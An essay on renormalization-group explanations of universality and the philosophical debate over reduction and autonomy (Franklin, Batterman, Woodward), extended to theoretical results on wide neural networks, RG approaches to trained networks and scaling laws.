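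$$-4J\sum_{\langle ij\rangle}\rho_i\rho_j-\mu\sum_i\rho_i=-J\sum_{\langle ij\rangle}s_is_j-\left(qJ+\frac{\mu}{2}\right)\sum_i s_i+\text{constant}$$

The right-hand side is an Ising magnet in a field. The translation is exact, but the lattice gas is only a rough model of a fluid. Swapping empty and occupied cells turns the model's liquid into its vapour, so the average of the two densities is half a molecule per cell at every temperature below the critical one. In the fluids Guggenheim studied, this average rises as the fluid cools, and at 10 per cent below the critical temperature it is about 7.5 per cent above the critical density. Franklin adds that the translation is not an RG result, so it cannot show that the RG explains why real fluids behave like magnets.

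Franklin thinks the field-theoretic method does better because its results about irrelevance are more general. Near the Gaussian fixed point in three dimensions, rescaling multiplies the coefficient of $\phi^n$ by $s^{3-n/2}$. The exponent is 1 for $\phi^4$, 0 for $\phi^6$ and $-1$ for $\phi^8$, and it keeps falling for higher powers. More detailed calculations show that the $\phi^6$ term is irrelevant too, at least to low orders of approximation. Any system that can be described by even powers of a one-component field should therefore have the same critical exponents. Franklin considers this an explanation by common features, which the RG shows to be sufficient.

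Batterman calls the idea that there are two kinds of renormalization group (RG) explanation a myth. The field $\phi$ is already an average over many molecules, and the usual Hamiltonian contains only even powers of $\phi$ because physicists designed it for systems with symmetry under $\phi \to -\phi$. Starting from this Hamiltonian therefore assumes universality instead of explaining it. Batterman cites Fisher's remark that separate studies have to connect such Hamiltonians with the atomic level, and takes those studies to include real-space methods.

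Franklin and Batterman thus each object that the other's preferred method assumes universality. For fluids, Batterman is right about the usual Hamiltonian, since no exact symmetry connects liquid with vapour and odd powers of $\phi$ should appear. But the field-theoretic method can include these terms. Adding a constant to $\phi$ removes the $\phi^3$ term and changes only the values of temperature and pressure at the critical point. The $\phi^5$ term is harder to remove because it grows near the Gaussian fixed point, where its exponent is $+1/2$. At the Ising fixed point, however, the leading asymmetric term that remains has a calculated exponent of about $-2.3$, so it shrinks by a factor of about five with each doubling of scale.

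This result also bears on Reutlinger's proposal. A fluid acquires the magnet's up–down symmetry only near its critical point, because the asymmetric terms become negligible there. So although the symmetry helps explain why members of the class behave alike, not all of them have it from the start.

The step from molecules to a field theory is still incomplete. Franklin acknowledges that physicists generally do not know which irrelevant terms distinguish one fluid from another, so nobody can trace a particular fluid's path on the usual flow diagrams. He takes some reassurance from crossover between universality classes. For example, a magnet whose spins can point in any direction but have slightly lower energy along one axis first behaves like a magnet in the $n=3$ class as it nears its critical temperature, and then, closer still, like an Ising magnet. Physicists can identify the term in the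 Hamiltonian that represents this energy difference and predict the change.

Such cases show that terms in a field theory can represent real differences between materials. But these terms are relevant, as Franklin notes, and universality depends on irrelevant ones.

### Explaining scale invariance from the lower level

In *Universality Reduced* (2019), Franklin argues that the RG explanation is reducible because its key assumption, the scale invariance of critical systems, can be explained in lower-level terms. Batterman also considers scale invariance crucial. He says that universality depends on a wide gap between the spacing of the molecules and the correlation length, with no characteristic length in between.

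The droplet formula from the discussion of condensation gives a rough idea of how a lower-level explanation might begin. When liquid and vapour coexist, making a droplet of radius $r$ costs only the free energy of its surface, $4\pi r^2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the surface tension. Random thermal motion can easily supply an energy of about $kT$, so droplets form freely up to a radius of about

$$r\approx\sqrt{\frac{kT}{4\pi\sigma}}$$

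In water at room temperature, this is about 0.07 nanometres, which is smaller than a molecule. One per cent below the critical temperature, the surface tension is a hundred times lower and the radius is about 1 nanometre. At 0.01 per cent below, the radius is about 18 nanometres. Closer to the critical point, liquid and vapour become more alike, a surface between them takes less energy to form, and droplets of a wider range of sizes appear.

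These estimates use measured surface tensions, which a full reduction would have to calculate from the forces between molecules. They also treat the surface as sharp, which becomes a poor approximation near the critical point. Still, nothing in this account suggests that molecular theory cannot explain scale invariance.

But scale invariance alone does not explain universality. The Ising and XY models are both scale-invariant at their critical points but have different exponents. Franklin similarly denies in the earlier paper that self-similarity is a common feature sufficient for universality. A lower-level account of scale invariance therefore justifies using the RG, but physicists still need the RG flow to determine which systems share exponents. This fits Franklin's conclusion in *Universality Reduced* that physicists should keep the RG explanation because, although the dependencies it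 relies on can be traced to lower levels, a bottom-up description would not be a better explanation.

### Causes and autonomy

Philosophers also disagree about whether RG explanations are causal. Batterman argues that they are not, because they ignore causal details. Reutlinger objects that a causal explanation can ignore such details too, but he agrees that RG explanations are non-causal, because he thinks their explanatory power comes from mathematical operations.

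Sullivan's *Universality Caused* argues that the use of mathematics does not settle whether an explanation is causal. Three children cannot share 23 strawberries equally without cutting them, because 23 is not divisible by 3. This explanation seems to depend on arithmetic alone. Newton's laws are also mathematical, but when we use them to explain a collision between billiard balls, the mathematics describes causes, or in Sullivan's terms has a "causal tether". Sullivan argues that those who deny that RG explanations are causal have not shown that this tether is missing, but does not claim to prove that the explanations are causal.

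Whether renormalization group (RG) explanations are causal makes little difference to autonomy. James Ladyman and Don Ross had used RG explanations to argue that higher-level causal facts are explanatorily emergent. Reutlinger (2017), in *Are causal facts really explanatorily emergent?*, replies that RG explanations are reductive. Reutlinger also considers them non-causal, so on this view an explanation can be non-causal without supporting autonomy. A causal reading would not rule out autonomy either, because one can often cite a change in temperature as the cause of a magnet's loss of magnetization without describing how each atom responds.

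## What kind of autonomy the explanation supports

People who call a large-scale theory autonomous can mean at least three things:

1. *Irreducibility.* Nobody can explain the theory's claims with the resources of a lower-level theory.
2. *Independence in use.* Scientists can explain phenomena with the theory without information about the lower level.
3. *Independence in justification.* Scientists can know that the theory is valid without having a lower-level theory.

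Woodward (2023), in *Batter (man)ing Fundamentalism*, gives an example of a science that is reducible but can still be used independently. Suppose every psychological property were identical to some neural property, so that the laws of psychology matched those of neuroscience exactly. Psychology would be reducible, so Fodor would deny that it was autonomous, but psychologists would never need to consult a neuroscientist.

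The RG explanation does not establish irreducibility. It starts from a space of microscopic Hamiltonians, and although physicists have not yet proved every step, that is no evidence that a proof is impossible. In their review of Batterman's *A Middle Way*, Franklin and Robertson (2022) join him in rejecting two weaker reductionist claims: that studying a system's components is always the best method, and that the best explanations are always at the most fundamental level. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, say that denying the second claim has become orthodoxy. But one can reject both claims and still think that the lower-level theory explains why the higher-level one works.

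The RG better supports independence in use. To predict $\beta$ for a newly discovered simple fluid, a physicist needs to know only that the fluid is three-dimensional, that its order parameter has one component and that its molecules attract one another over short distances. This independence is incomplete, because the range of the forces is a fact about molecules.

### Can a micro-theory license ignoring itself?

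It is harder to use the renormalization group to show that a macro-theory can be justified independently of micro-theory, because the argument that molecular details do not matter is itself about molecules. A physicist who trusts the macro-theory for this reason is relying on a micro-theory. The argument can justify using the macro-theory without working out the details, but it cannot show that we could know the macro-theory is valid without any micro-theory.

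A weaker claim, that the physicist does not need any particular micro-theory, is more plausible. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, points out that any micro-theory with certain general features leads to the ideal gas law. Quantum mechanics and some nearly Newtonian models both have these features, so someone can derive the law from the features without knowing which theory is true. But Woodward adds that the features explain how gases behave only because the actual laws of nature have them, so someone has to find out that they do.

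Scientists can also learn that a macro-theory is valid by testing it. Guggenheim needed no molecular theory to see that data for eight fluids fall on one curve, and engineers relied on fluid mechanics before physicists agreed that molecules exist. This independence is real, but it is limited by the range and precision of the tests. For example, the 1971 measurements were too rough to show that helium's lambda transition and ordinary fluids belong to different classes, and scientists cannot tell from a rough agreement how much precision they need.

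### Conditional irrelevance

In *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, Robertson (2021) asks why other sciences can mostly ignore fundamental physics even though everything they study depends on it. If matter were classical, atoms would be unstable and biologists would have nothing to study. Yet the discovery of quantum mechanics left most of biology unchanged. Robertson thinks philosophers have made this puzzling by considering only two options. One is full autonomy, on which God could settle all the physical facts and still freely choose the biological ones. The other is merely apparent autonomy, on which physics matters to every question in biology but the calculations are too hard for us.

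Woodward's notion of conditional irrelevance allows for something in between. Let $E$ be what we want to explain, $X$ the macro-variables and $Y$ the micro-variables. An intervention on a variable is, roughly, a change that can affect $E$ only through that variable. $Y$ is irrelevant to $E$ conditional on $X$ if

- some interventions on $X$ change $E$,
- some interventions on $Y$ change $E$, and
- once $X$ has a fixed value, no intervention on $Y$ that is compatible with this value changes $E$.

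If the micro-state $y$ determines both the macro-variables, $X=G(y)$, and the outcome, $E=F(y)$, we can write the last condition as

$$G(y)=G(y')\;\Rightarrow\;F(y)=F(y')$$

Equivalently, $F(y)=f(G(y))$ for some function $f$, so the macro-variables contain everything in the micro-state that makes a difference to $E$. Woodward's simplest example is a pigeon that pecks at red targets. The shade of the target makes a difference to whether the pigeon pecks, since some shades are red and others are not. Once we know the target is red, its exact shade makes no further difference.

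Conditional irrelevance is much stronger than multiple realizability, which requires only that some different micro-states share a value of $X$. Woodward imagines that the generalizations of everyday psychology hold for human brains only when their wiring and chemistry are in one very special condition, and for silicon-based Martian brains only in another. These generalizations would be multiply realizable, but they would fail after almost any disturbance to either kind of brain. A psychologist would have to study both human and Martian neurobiology to know when the generalizations applied.

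Exact conditional irrelevance is probably rare, so Woodward allows weaker versions in which the micro-variables matter only for unusual values or outside a certain range. Once we fix the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas, the exact positions and velocities of its molecules almost never affect its large-scale behaviour. The exceptions include arrangements that would bring every molecule into the left half of the container one second later. Woodward describes the exceptions as a set of measure zero, which is slightly too strong for a finite gas. For an ideal gas of 100 molecules, about one arrangement in $10^{30}$ is an exception of this kind.

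### Compatibility with reduction

The equation $F(y)=f(G(y))$ is a fact about $F$, the function that connects the micro-state with the outcome. Someone with a complete micro-theory could in principle derive it, so autonomy in Woodward's sense is compatible with reduction. But this autonomy does not follow from the claim that microphysics determines everything about a gas, because microphysics could determine the gas's behaviour in such a way that every detail mattered. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff call this possibility "model chaos", and say that in such a world we would have to model a bulldozer's quarks to model the bulldozer.

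Woodward argues only that, given conditional irrelevance, a macro-explanation is no worse than a complete micro-explanation, and that we can actually produce the macro-explanation. This is weaker than Batterman's 2002 claim that the fundamental theory is explanatorily inadequate.

At a 2023 workshop on Batterman's book, Woodward asked whether conditional irrelevance captures part of what RG methods show. Conditional irrelevance fits critical exponents well. Let $X$ include the dimension, the symmetry of the order parameter and the range of the forces, and let $Y$ be the interaction strengths. Some changes in the interactions alter the exponents, for example by making the forces long-range, but within a universality class the exponents stay the same under changes that keep $X$ fixed.

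For the order parameter itself, the irrelevance is only approximate away from the critical point. In the three-dimensional Ising class, the leading correction from the irrelevant parameters is proportional to about $t^{0.52}$. This factor is 0.09 at one per cent from the critical temperature and 0.008 at a hundredth of a per cent. Its coefficient differs between substances. The autonomy therefore extends over the range of $t$ in which the correction stays below a chosen acceptable error.

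### Viscosity

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. For a fluid of constant density $\rho$ and viscosity $\zeta$, with velocity $\mathbf u$ and pressure $p$,

$$\rho\left(\frac{\partial\mathbf u}{\partial t}+\mathbf u\cdot\nabla\mathbf u\right)=-\nabla p+\zeta\,\nabla^2\mathbf u$$

The left side is mass times acceleration for a small volume of fluid, and the right side is the force on it from pressure and internal friction. The only facts about the molecules that matter are those that affect $\rho$ and $\zeta$. If we measure lengths in units of the width $L$ of an obstacle, and speeds in units of the speed $U$ of the oncoming flow, even these two numbers appear only in one combination, the Reynolds number:

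$$\mathrm{Re}=\frac{\rho UL}{\zeta}$$

The ratio $\zeta/\rho$ is about 15 times as large for air as for water at room temperature. Air moving slowly past an obstacle therefore flows in the same pattern as water moving at about a fifteenth of the speed. For a given Reynolds number and obstacle shape, the pattern is the same whether the molecules are water or nitrogen.

A fluid's viscosity depends on its molecules. Heating water from 20 to 100 degrees Celsius reduces its viscosity by a factor of about 3.5, whereas heating air by the same amount raises its viscosity by about 20 per cent. Heat helps the molecules of a liquid squeeze past their neighbours. In a gas, viscosity comes from molecules that carry momentum between layers moving at different speeds, and they carry it faster when the gas is hot. The Navier–Stokes equations cannot explain this difference between liquids and gases.

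Autonomy is therefore a matter of degree for Woodward. The form of the equations needs no correction from molecular theory, but the equations need a few numbers, such as the viscosity, that depend on the molecules. One can measure these numbers without knowing anything about molecules. In the channel flow described earlier, with a driving force $G$ per unit volume and a width $w$, the top speed is $Gw^2/8\zeta$. Measuring it once gives $\zeta$, which one can then use to calculate other flows of the same fluid. An engineer needs molecular theory only to explain the viscosity or to predict it for a fluid that nobody has measured.

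Sometimes the equations themselves need correcting. The Navier–Stokes equations are accurate only when molecules collide many times while crossing any distance over which the flow changes. In air at sea level, a molecule travels less than a tenth of a micrometre between collisions, so this condition holds for an aeroplane. At an altitude of 100 kilometres it travels about ten centimetres, and the equations fail for objects of that size. Woodward's example of a breakdown is the classical statistical mechanics of gases, which works well for many purposes but not for specific heats. It gives nitrogen a heat capacity at constant volume of $7k/2$ per molecule, but the measured value at room temperature is about $5k/2$, and explaining the difference requires quantum mechanics.

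Autonomy also depends on what one is explaining. Lawrence Shapiro and Thomas Polger doubt that multiple realizability is common. In one of their cases, experimenters rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex. The animals can see, but they perform differently from normal ferrets on some fine visual tasks. Shapiro and Polger infer that the two kinds of brain do not realize the same property. Woodward replies that by this standard water and oil would not share the laws of fluid mechanics, since their viscosities differ. Both kinds of ferret can perform some of the same visual tasks, and it is worth asking how such different tissue makes this possible, even if the ferrets differ on other tasks.

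### Irrelevant under the flow, but not to the outcome

In the RG, "irrelevant" describes how a parameter changes under coarse-graining, whereas in Woodward's sense it describes a variable's effect on a particular outcome. The diagonal interaction in Batterman's square-lattice magnet, for instance, is irrelevant to $\beta$ but highly relevant to the critical temperature.

Some parameters shrink to zero under the flow but still affect the behaviour near the critical point. Michael Fisher called such a parameter a dangerous irrelevant variable. In *Phase transitions above the upper critical dimension*, Berche, Ellis and colleagues (2022) work through the standard example, the $\phi^4$ theory in more than four dimensions.

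Recall that the temperature-like parameter $r$ grows by a factor of $s^2$ when we coarse-grain by a factor $s$, and that the coefficient $u$ of $\phi^4$ changes by a factor of $s^{4-d}$. In five dimensions, doubling the scale halves $u$. The magnetization obeys

$$m(r,u)=s^{-(d-2)/2}\,m\big(s^2r,\;s^{4-d}u\big)$$

Below the critical temperature $r$ is negative. Choosing $s=|r|^{-1/2}$ gives

$$m(r,u)=|r|^{(d-2)/4}\,m\big(-1,\;|r|^{(d-4)/2}u\big)$$

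The second argument on the right approaches zero as $r$ does. If we follow the usual reasoning and set it to zero, we get $\beta=(d-2)/4$, or 3/4 in five dimensions. But the correct value above four dimensions is the mean-field value, 1/2.

The mistake is to assume that $m(-1,u)$ has a finite value at $u=0$. A uniform magnetization $\phi$ has an energy per unit volume of

$$\tfrac12r\phi^2+\tfrac1{4!}u\phi^4$$

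When $r$ is negative, the first term favours an ever larger magnetization, and only the second term limits it. The minimum is at

$$\phi=\sqrt{\frac{-6r}{u}}$$

which grows without bound as $u$ goes to zero. The factor $m(-1,|r|^{(d-4)/2}u)$ is therefore proportional to $|r|^{-(d-4)/4}u^{-1/2}$. Multiplying it by $|r|^{(d-2)/4}$ gives

$$m\propto|r|^{1/2}\,u^{-1/2}$$

and $\beta$ is 1/2 in any dimension above four. Moving 100 times closer to the critical temperature in five dimensions reduces the magnetization by a factor of 10, whereas setting $u$ to zero too early would predict a factor of about 32.

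| Exponent in five dimensions | With $u$ set to zero | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$, magnetization below $T_c$ | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| $\delta$, where $m\propto h^{1/\delta}$ at $T_c$ | 7/3 | 3 |
| $\alpha$, specific heat | −1/2 | 0 |
| $\gamma$, susceptibility | 1 | 1 |
| $\nu$, correlation length | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The exponent $\beta$ is 1/2 for every positive value of $u$. Changes in $u$ that keep it positive are therefore irrelevant to $\beta$ in Woodward's sense, although they affect the size of the magnetization. However, we cannot leave $u$ out of the theory. Showing that the value of a detail makes no difference is thus weaker than showing that a model without the detail would behave the same way.

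In a 1982 lecture that Berche and colleagues quote, Fisher concluded that the usual relations among exponents depend on tacit assumptions about functions like $m(-1,u)$. He called the phenomenon "although not common, … not truly exceptional". His correction left two problems for later physicists. The relation $\nu d=2-\alpha$ fails in five dimensions, where the left side is 5/2 and the right side 2, and the standard formulas for finite samples seemed to fail as well. Berche and colleagues trace both failures to $u$, which they argue also affects the correlation length in finite samples. They regard the theory as settled for samples with periodic boundaries, where opposite edges join up, but incomplete for samples with free surfaces.

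Dangerous irrelevant variables also occur in three dimensions. Suppose a magnet's spins can turn in a plane, but the crystal slightly favours six directions. The term for this preference shrinks under the flow near the critical point, and the magnet has the exponents of the XY class. Below the critical temperature, its magnetization still settles along one of the six favoured directions.

### Batterman on intermediate scales

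In *A Middle Way*, Batterman explains autonomy by structures larger than atoms but much smaller than the whole object. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the book's main tool as "hydrodynamic methods", which Kadanoff and Paul Martin developed. These methods follow conserved quantities, such as momentum, in systems close to equilibrium. Disturbances in these quantities last much longer than the random collisions of molecules, because a conserved quantity cannot disappear locally and has to spread out.

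For example, suppose the sideways velocity of water varies from place to place as a wave of length $\ell$. By the Navier–Stokes equations, friction damps this wave in a time of about

$$\frac{\rho\,\ell^2}{4\pi^2\zeta}$$

For a wavelength of one millimetre, the decay time is 0.025 seconds, more than ten billion times as long as the picosecond or so in which neighbouring molecules exchange momentum. The molecules lose nearly all trace of their individual starting velocities long before the wave dies away. At a wavelength of ten nanometres, the decay time is only 2.5 picoseconds, close to the time molecules take to exchange momentum, so a description that ignores the molecules is no longer reliable.

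Batterman's other main examples come from materials science. A steel beam looks uniform but consists of small grains. In a 2022 talk, *Multiscale Modeling in Physics and Materials Science*, Batterman argues that such structures justify and explain the continued use of theories that treat the beam as uniform. To connect the two descriptions, engineers study a representative volume element, a sample large enough to contain many grains but small compared with the whole object. For a powder with micrometre-sized grains, a tenth of a millimetre may be enough, whereas an earth dam with stones several centimetres wide requires tens of metres.

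It might seem that one could just average the properties of the ingredients. Consider a composite that is half a material of stiffness 10 and half a material of stiffness 1, arranged in alternating layers. If we pull along the layers, both materials stretch by the same amount and the stiff one carries most of the load. If we pull across the layers, both carry the same load and the soft one does most of the stretching. *Property Averaging of Composites* gives the formulas for the two cases, using glass fibres in epoxy as the example. Here they yield

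$$E_{\text{along}}=\tfrac12\cdot10+\tfrac12\cdot1=5.5,\qquad \frac1{E_{\text{across}}}=\frac{1/2}{10}+\frac{1/2}{1}=0.55,\quad E_{\text{across}}\approx1.82$$

If both materials narrow by the same ratio when stretched, the stiffness of any other arrangement lies between these two values. The upper value is three times the lower, so the proportions of the two materials alone do not determine the stiffness.

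Electrical conductivity obeys the same two formulas. In 1962 Zvi Hashin and Shmuel Shtrikman proved tighter bounds for mixtures that have the same properties in every direction. For equal parts of materials with conductivities 10 and 1, the bounds are 2.8 and 4.7. The mixture reaches the higher value when the better conductor surrounds separate grains of the poorer one, and the lower value when the arrangement is reversed. If we replace the poorer conductor with a perfect insulator, the bounds become 0 and 4. The lower bound is 0 because no current can flow if the conducting grains do not touch. Franklin and Robertson emphasize the same point in Batterman's discussion of conductors and insulators, which is that connectivity matters and averaging discards information about it.

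Engineers often describe a material's structure with correlation functions. One such function gives the probability that both ends of a line segment of length $r$, dropped at random into the material, land in the better conductor. In a disordered half-and-half mixture, this probability is 1/2 for very short segments and falls to 1/4 for long ones. The length over which it falls indicates the size of the grains.

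But this function does not determine the conductivity. In a half-and-half mixture, the probability that both ends land in the better conductor equals the probability that both land in the poorer one. So exchanging the two materials leaves the function unchanged, although it can change the conductivity from 4.7 to 2.8. Defending Batterman's approach for a particular material therefore requires identifying which structures matter, as well as the scale at which they occur.

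Batterman argues that intermediate-scale variables are more "natural" than microscopic ones, meaning better suited to explaining certain behaviour. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this conclusion exciting but complains that Batterman does not connect it with existing philosophical work on classification. Natural variables do not, however, make the large-scale theory irreducible. If a material's atoms determine how its grains are arranged, and that arrangement determines its conductivity, then the atoms determine the conductivity.

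Woodward finds this argument unhelpful because it does not explain why scientists keep using the intermediate step. One reason they do is that the laws governing single atoms do not determine how the grains are arranged. The same steel is much harder if it cools quickly than if it cools slowly, because its internal structure depends on how it cooled. A reductionist can include the arrangement of the atoms in the lower-level description, but has to look at the grains to learn which features of that arrangement matter.

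Unlike a fluid at its critical point, the composite has a characteristic intermediate length, the size of its grains, and the arrangement of those grains affects the outcome. Both cases involve a kind of autonomy, but atomic details can be ignored for different reasons in each.

### What a claim of autonomy has to state

Because the reasons and the limits vary so much, saying that a theory is autonomous conveys little by itself. A useful claim has to state four things:

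1. *What is explained.* The same interaction can be irrelevant to a critical exponent but not to a critical temperature.
2. *Which variations are covered.* A result about all fluids with short-range forces does not extend to long-range forces, and a result about positive values of $u$ does not extend to $u=0$.
3. *Why these variations do not matter.* Without a reason, one has only a pattern in the cases tested so far and little basis for extending it to new ones.
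4. *Where the claim fails.* This includes how large the errors become as one approaches the limits.

| | Exponent $\beta$ of a simple fluid | Flow of water through a pipe | Conductivity of a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is explained | how the density gap closes near the critical point | how velocity varies across the pipe | the current at a given voltage |
| Variations covered | shapes of molecules and details of their short-range forces | molecular arrangements with the same density and viscosity | atomic details that leave the grains and their conductivities unchanged |
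| Why they do not matter | their effects shrink under the RG flow | momentum spreads much more slowly than molecules collide | each grain contains enough atoms to behave like a large piece of the same material |
| Where the claim fails | far from the critical point | in channels only a few molecules wide | when grains are only a few atoms wide |

Only the claim about $\beta$ depends on the RG. A large-scale theory can therefore be autonomous without a critical fixed point if someone can give another reason why the details do not matter, but an analogy with critical phenomena is not such a reason.

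## What has been derived about neural networks from scale and statistics alone

A neural network is a function built from layers of units. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function called the activation function. The number of units in a layer is its width. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures the network's errors on a set of examples.

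Large networks have billions of weights, but some of their large-scale behaviour is simple. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a "mechanics" of training is emerging. Researchers know the equations of training exactly and can record every weight, so the difficulty is complexity, not missing information. The paper compares behaviour that many different networks share with critical phenomena and RG flow, and says that such behaviour shows which phenomena need explaining. Guggenheim showed in 1945 that data for eight fluids fall on one curve, but physicists explained why only in the 1970s. For each result about networks, we therefore need to know whether someone has derived that the details make no difference or only observed it.

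### Signals in an untrained network

The clearest derivations concern wide networks before training. Let $z_j$ be the weighted sum that unit $j$ receives and $\phi$ the activation function. A unit in the next layer then receives

$$z_i'=\sum_{j=1}^{n}W_{ij}\,\phi(z_j)$$

where $n$ is the width. Suppose the weights $W_{ij}$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $C/n$. When $n$ is large, $z_i'$ is a sum of many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is nearly Gaussian, and only the variance of the weights matters. A single number, the variance $K$ of the sums, then describes a layer, and it changes from one layer to the next by the rule

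$$K'=C\,\langle\phi(z)^2\rangle$$

where the average is over a Gaussian $z$ with variance $K$.

A common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. This removes half of the average of $z^2$, so

$$K'=\frac C2\,K$$

If $C$ is 2, the variance stays the same at every depth. If it is 1.8, each layer multiplies the variance by 0.9, and after 50 layers about 0.5 per cent is left. If it is 2.2, the variance grows by a factor of about 117 over the same depth. Deep networks are hard to train when signals vanish or explode, so the starting weights have to be close to the critical value.

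The variance changes by a factor of $e$ over $1/|\ln(C/2)|$ layers, which is 9.5 layers at $C=1.8$ and about 100 at $C=1.98$. This number diverges at the critical value, $C=2$, much as the correlation length does at a critical temperature.

Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin extend this analysis to other activation functions in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) and find that the functions fall into universality classes. ReLU belongs to a class in which the variance stays constant at the critical $C$. The hyperbolic tangent and the sine belong to another class, whose critical $C$ is 1. Near zero, both have the form $\phi(z)=z-\tfrac16sz^3+\dots$, with $s=2$ for the hyperbolic tangent and $s=1$ for the sine. Squaring this and averaging gives, for small $K$,

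$$K'=K-sK^2+\dots,\qquad\text{so}\qquad K\approx\frac{1}{s\,\ell}$$

after a large number $\ell$ of layers. With either function, the variance falls in inverse proportion to depth, but it is about twice as large for the sine. As with fluids and magnets, the power is the same and the factor in front differs. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021), also by Roberts, gives the general result that behaviour within a class depends on only a few Taylor coefficients of the activation function, such as $s$. Some functions, including the logistic sigmoid, have no critical setting at all.

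This theory explains how strong a signal is at a given depth. The activation function and the distribution of the weights can vary, and we can derive from the theory that most of their details are irrelevant. The flow differs from the RG in that a layer transforms the signal, whereas a round of the RG changes only the description of a magnet. We can therefore measure each step of the flow inside the network, and the number of steps is the number of layers.

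### How far the infinite-width limit can be trusted

The Gaussian description is exact only when the width is infinite. At finite width, the average signal strength in a layer differs from one random set of weights to another. For ReLU with Gaussian weights and $C=2$, each layer multiplies the strength by a random factor with mean 1 and variance $5/n$. After $L$ layers, the variance of the strength, relative to the square of its mean, is

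$$\left(1+\frac5n\right)^L-1\approx\frac{5L}{n}$$

where the approximation holds if $L/n$ is small. In a network 1,000 units wide and 50 layers deep, the typical spread (the square root of this number) is 53 per cent of the mean. A network 100 units wide and 5 layers deep has the same ratio of depth to width and almost exactly the same spread. Making the 50-layer network 10,000 units wide reduces the spread to 16 per cent.

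The ratio $L/n$ also controls the finite-width corrections for other activation functions, but the number 5 changes to 2, for example, if there is no activation function. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, this ratio sets both the size of the corrections and the limit beyond which the theory fails. The order of the limits therefore matters, as it does in Palacios's account of finite magnets. The fluctuations disappear if the width goes to infinity at a fixed depth, but they grow without bound if the depth goes to infinity at a fixed width. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* accordingly describes infinite width as an unstable fixed point.

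This is the kind of infinite limit that Norton and Butterfield recommend. It gives a simple approximation for finite networks, and we can calculate the error.

A more serious limitation concerns training. In the infinite-width limit, with the usual scaling, each weight moves so little during training that the outputs of the hidden layers, called features, stay as they were at the start. The network only learns new combinations of these random features, which researchers call lazy learning. For this reason, Roberts considers the strict limit a toy model of limited use, and uses the terms in $L/n$ to describe how features begin to change.

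Other ways of scaling the weights and the size of the training steps let features change at infinite width. One of them, μP, is common in experiments on large networks. But the classes of activation functions described above come from the flow at the start of training. After training changes the weights, they are no longer independent random numbers, so the argument from the central limit theorem no longer applies as it stands. Two activation functions in the same class could therefore still lead to trained networks that behave differently.

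### Renormalizing trained networks

Early attempts to connect deep learning with the renormalization group (RG) compared each layer with a step of coarse-graining. According to *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (2024), none of this work had predicted how well a network performs on new examples. That paper applies the RG to the outputs of trained networks by averaging over the patterns in the data that a network has too few examples to learn.

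Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, add the rescaling step, without which we cannot classify parameters as relevant or irrelevant. They start from a very wide network and write its output as a sum of patterns, numbered $k=1,2,3,\dots$ from the easiest to learn to the hardest. The ease of learning a pattern is measured by a number $\lambda_k$. After training on $D$ examples, the network reproduces a fraction

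$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa/D}$$

of pattern $k$, where $\kappa$ is the amount of noise in the training. It learns most of a pattern if $\lambda_kD$ is much larger than $\kappa$ and almost nothing if it is much smaller. In many real datasets $\lambda_k$ falls roughly as a power, $k^{-(1+a)}$. The number of patterns the network can learn then grows as $D^{1/(1+a)}$. If $a$ is 0.2, ten times as much data makes about 6.8 times as many patterns learnable.

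Each round of this RG sums over the hardest remaining patterns and rescales $k$, until only the learnable patterns are left. Peraza Coppola and colleagues then add a weak interaction between the patterns, which can represent either finite width or a change in the loss function. The interaction grows under the flow, so it is relevant. But with more data, fewer patterns are unlearnable, so the flow is shorter and the interaction grows less. Two networks that differ in the strength of this interaction therefore become more alike as data increases.

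This is a derivation of irrelevance, but the networks become alike because a short flow doesn't amplify their differences, not because a long flow removes them, as it does for fluids. The result applies only to networks close to the lazy limit, and it assumes that the data have a power-law spectrum. The interaction has a range of possible growth exponents rather than a single one. The flow equations depend explicitly on how far the flow has gone, so they have no fixed point of the kind that governs fluids and magnets. Peraza Coppola and colleagues add that deep learning researchers, unlike physicists, have no agreed definition of scale for data or models.

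Gong and Xia (2026), in *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family*, prove a different connection, for fully connected networks trained on data from an exponential family of distributions. At the training optimum, the parameters that describe the network's features equal the fixed points of the data's corresponding parameters under an RG flow. Gong and Xia had earlier proved a similar result for data from the one-dimensional Ising model, but that model has no critical point above zero temperature, so the result could not show that a network reproduces critical behaviour. Both proofs assume that the data have a simple mathematical form, and no such form is known for images or text.

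Other recent work fits an RG to experiments or conjectures that one exists. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) studies grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later does well on new ones. It describes the network with two couplings and fits a linear map from their values before a round of coarse-graining to their values after it. The fit uses 65 points that differ in training time and in the strength of a penalty on large weights. The eigenvalues of the fitted map give exponents like those for temperature and magnetic field. The map describes the transition compactly, but it was fitted to the behaviour it describes. A map with only two couplings also cannot show that all the other differences between networks disappear under coarse-graining, just as the first-order calculation for the triangular lattice, which had only one coupling,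 could not show universality.

*A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) conjectures that different learning methods, including neural networks and boosted decision trees, approach the same fixed point. It acknowledges that the conjecture cannot be tested until someone defines the operator and the couplings involved.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) is more cautious and does not expect universality or criticality to hold in neural networks generally. Establishing a property like universality for a family of models could guarantee that small changes in data, starting weights or architecture would not greatly alter a network's most important features. The basins of attraction in the theory of magnets provide this sort of guarantee, but no one has yet derived an equivalent for ordinary trained networks.

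### Deriving the exponent of a scaling law

The best-known regularities in deep learning are neural scaling laws. As researchers increase the data, model size or computing power, the loss falls roughly as a power law towards a minimum. Power laws also appear near critical points, but they have many other causes, so a power law is not in itself evidence of a renormalization group (RG) fixed point.

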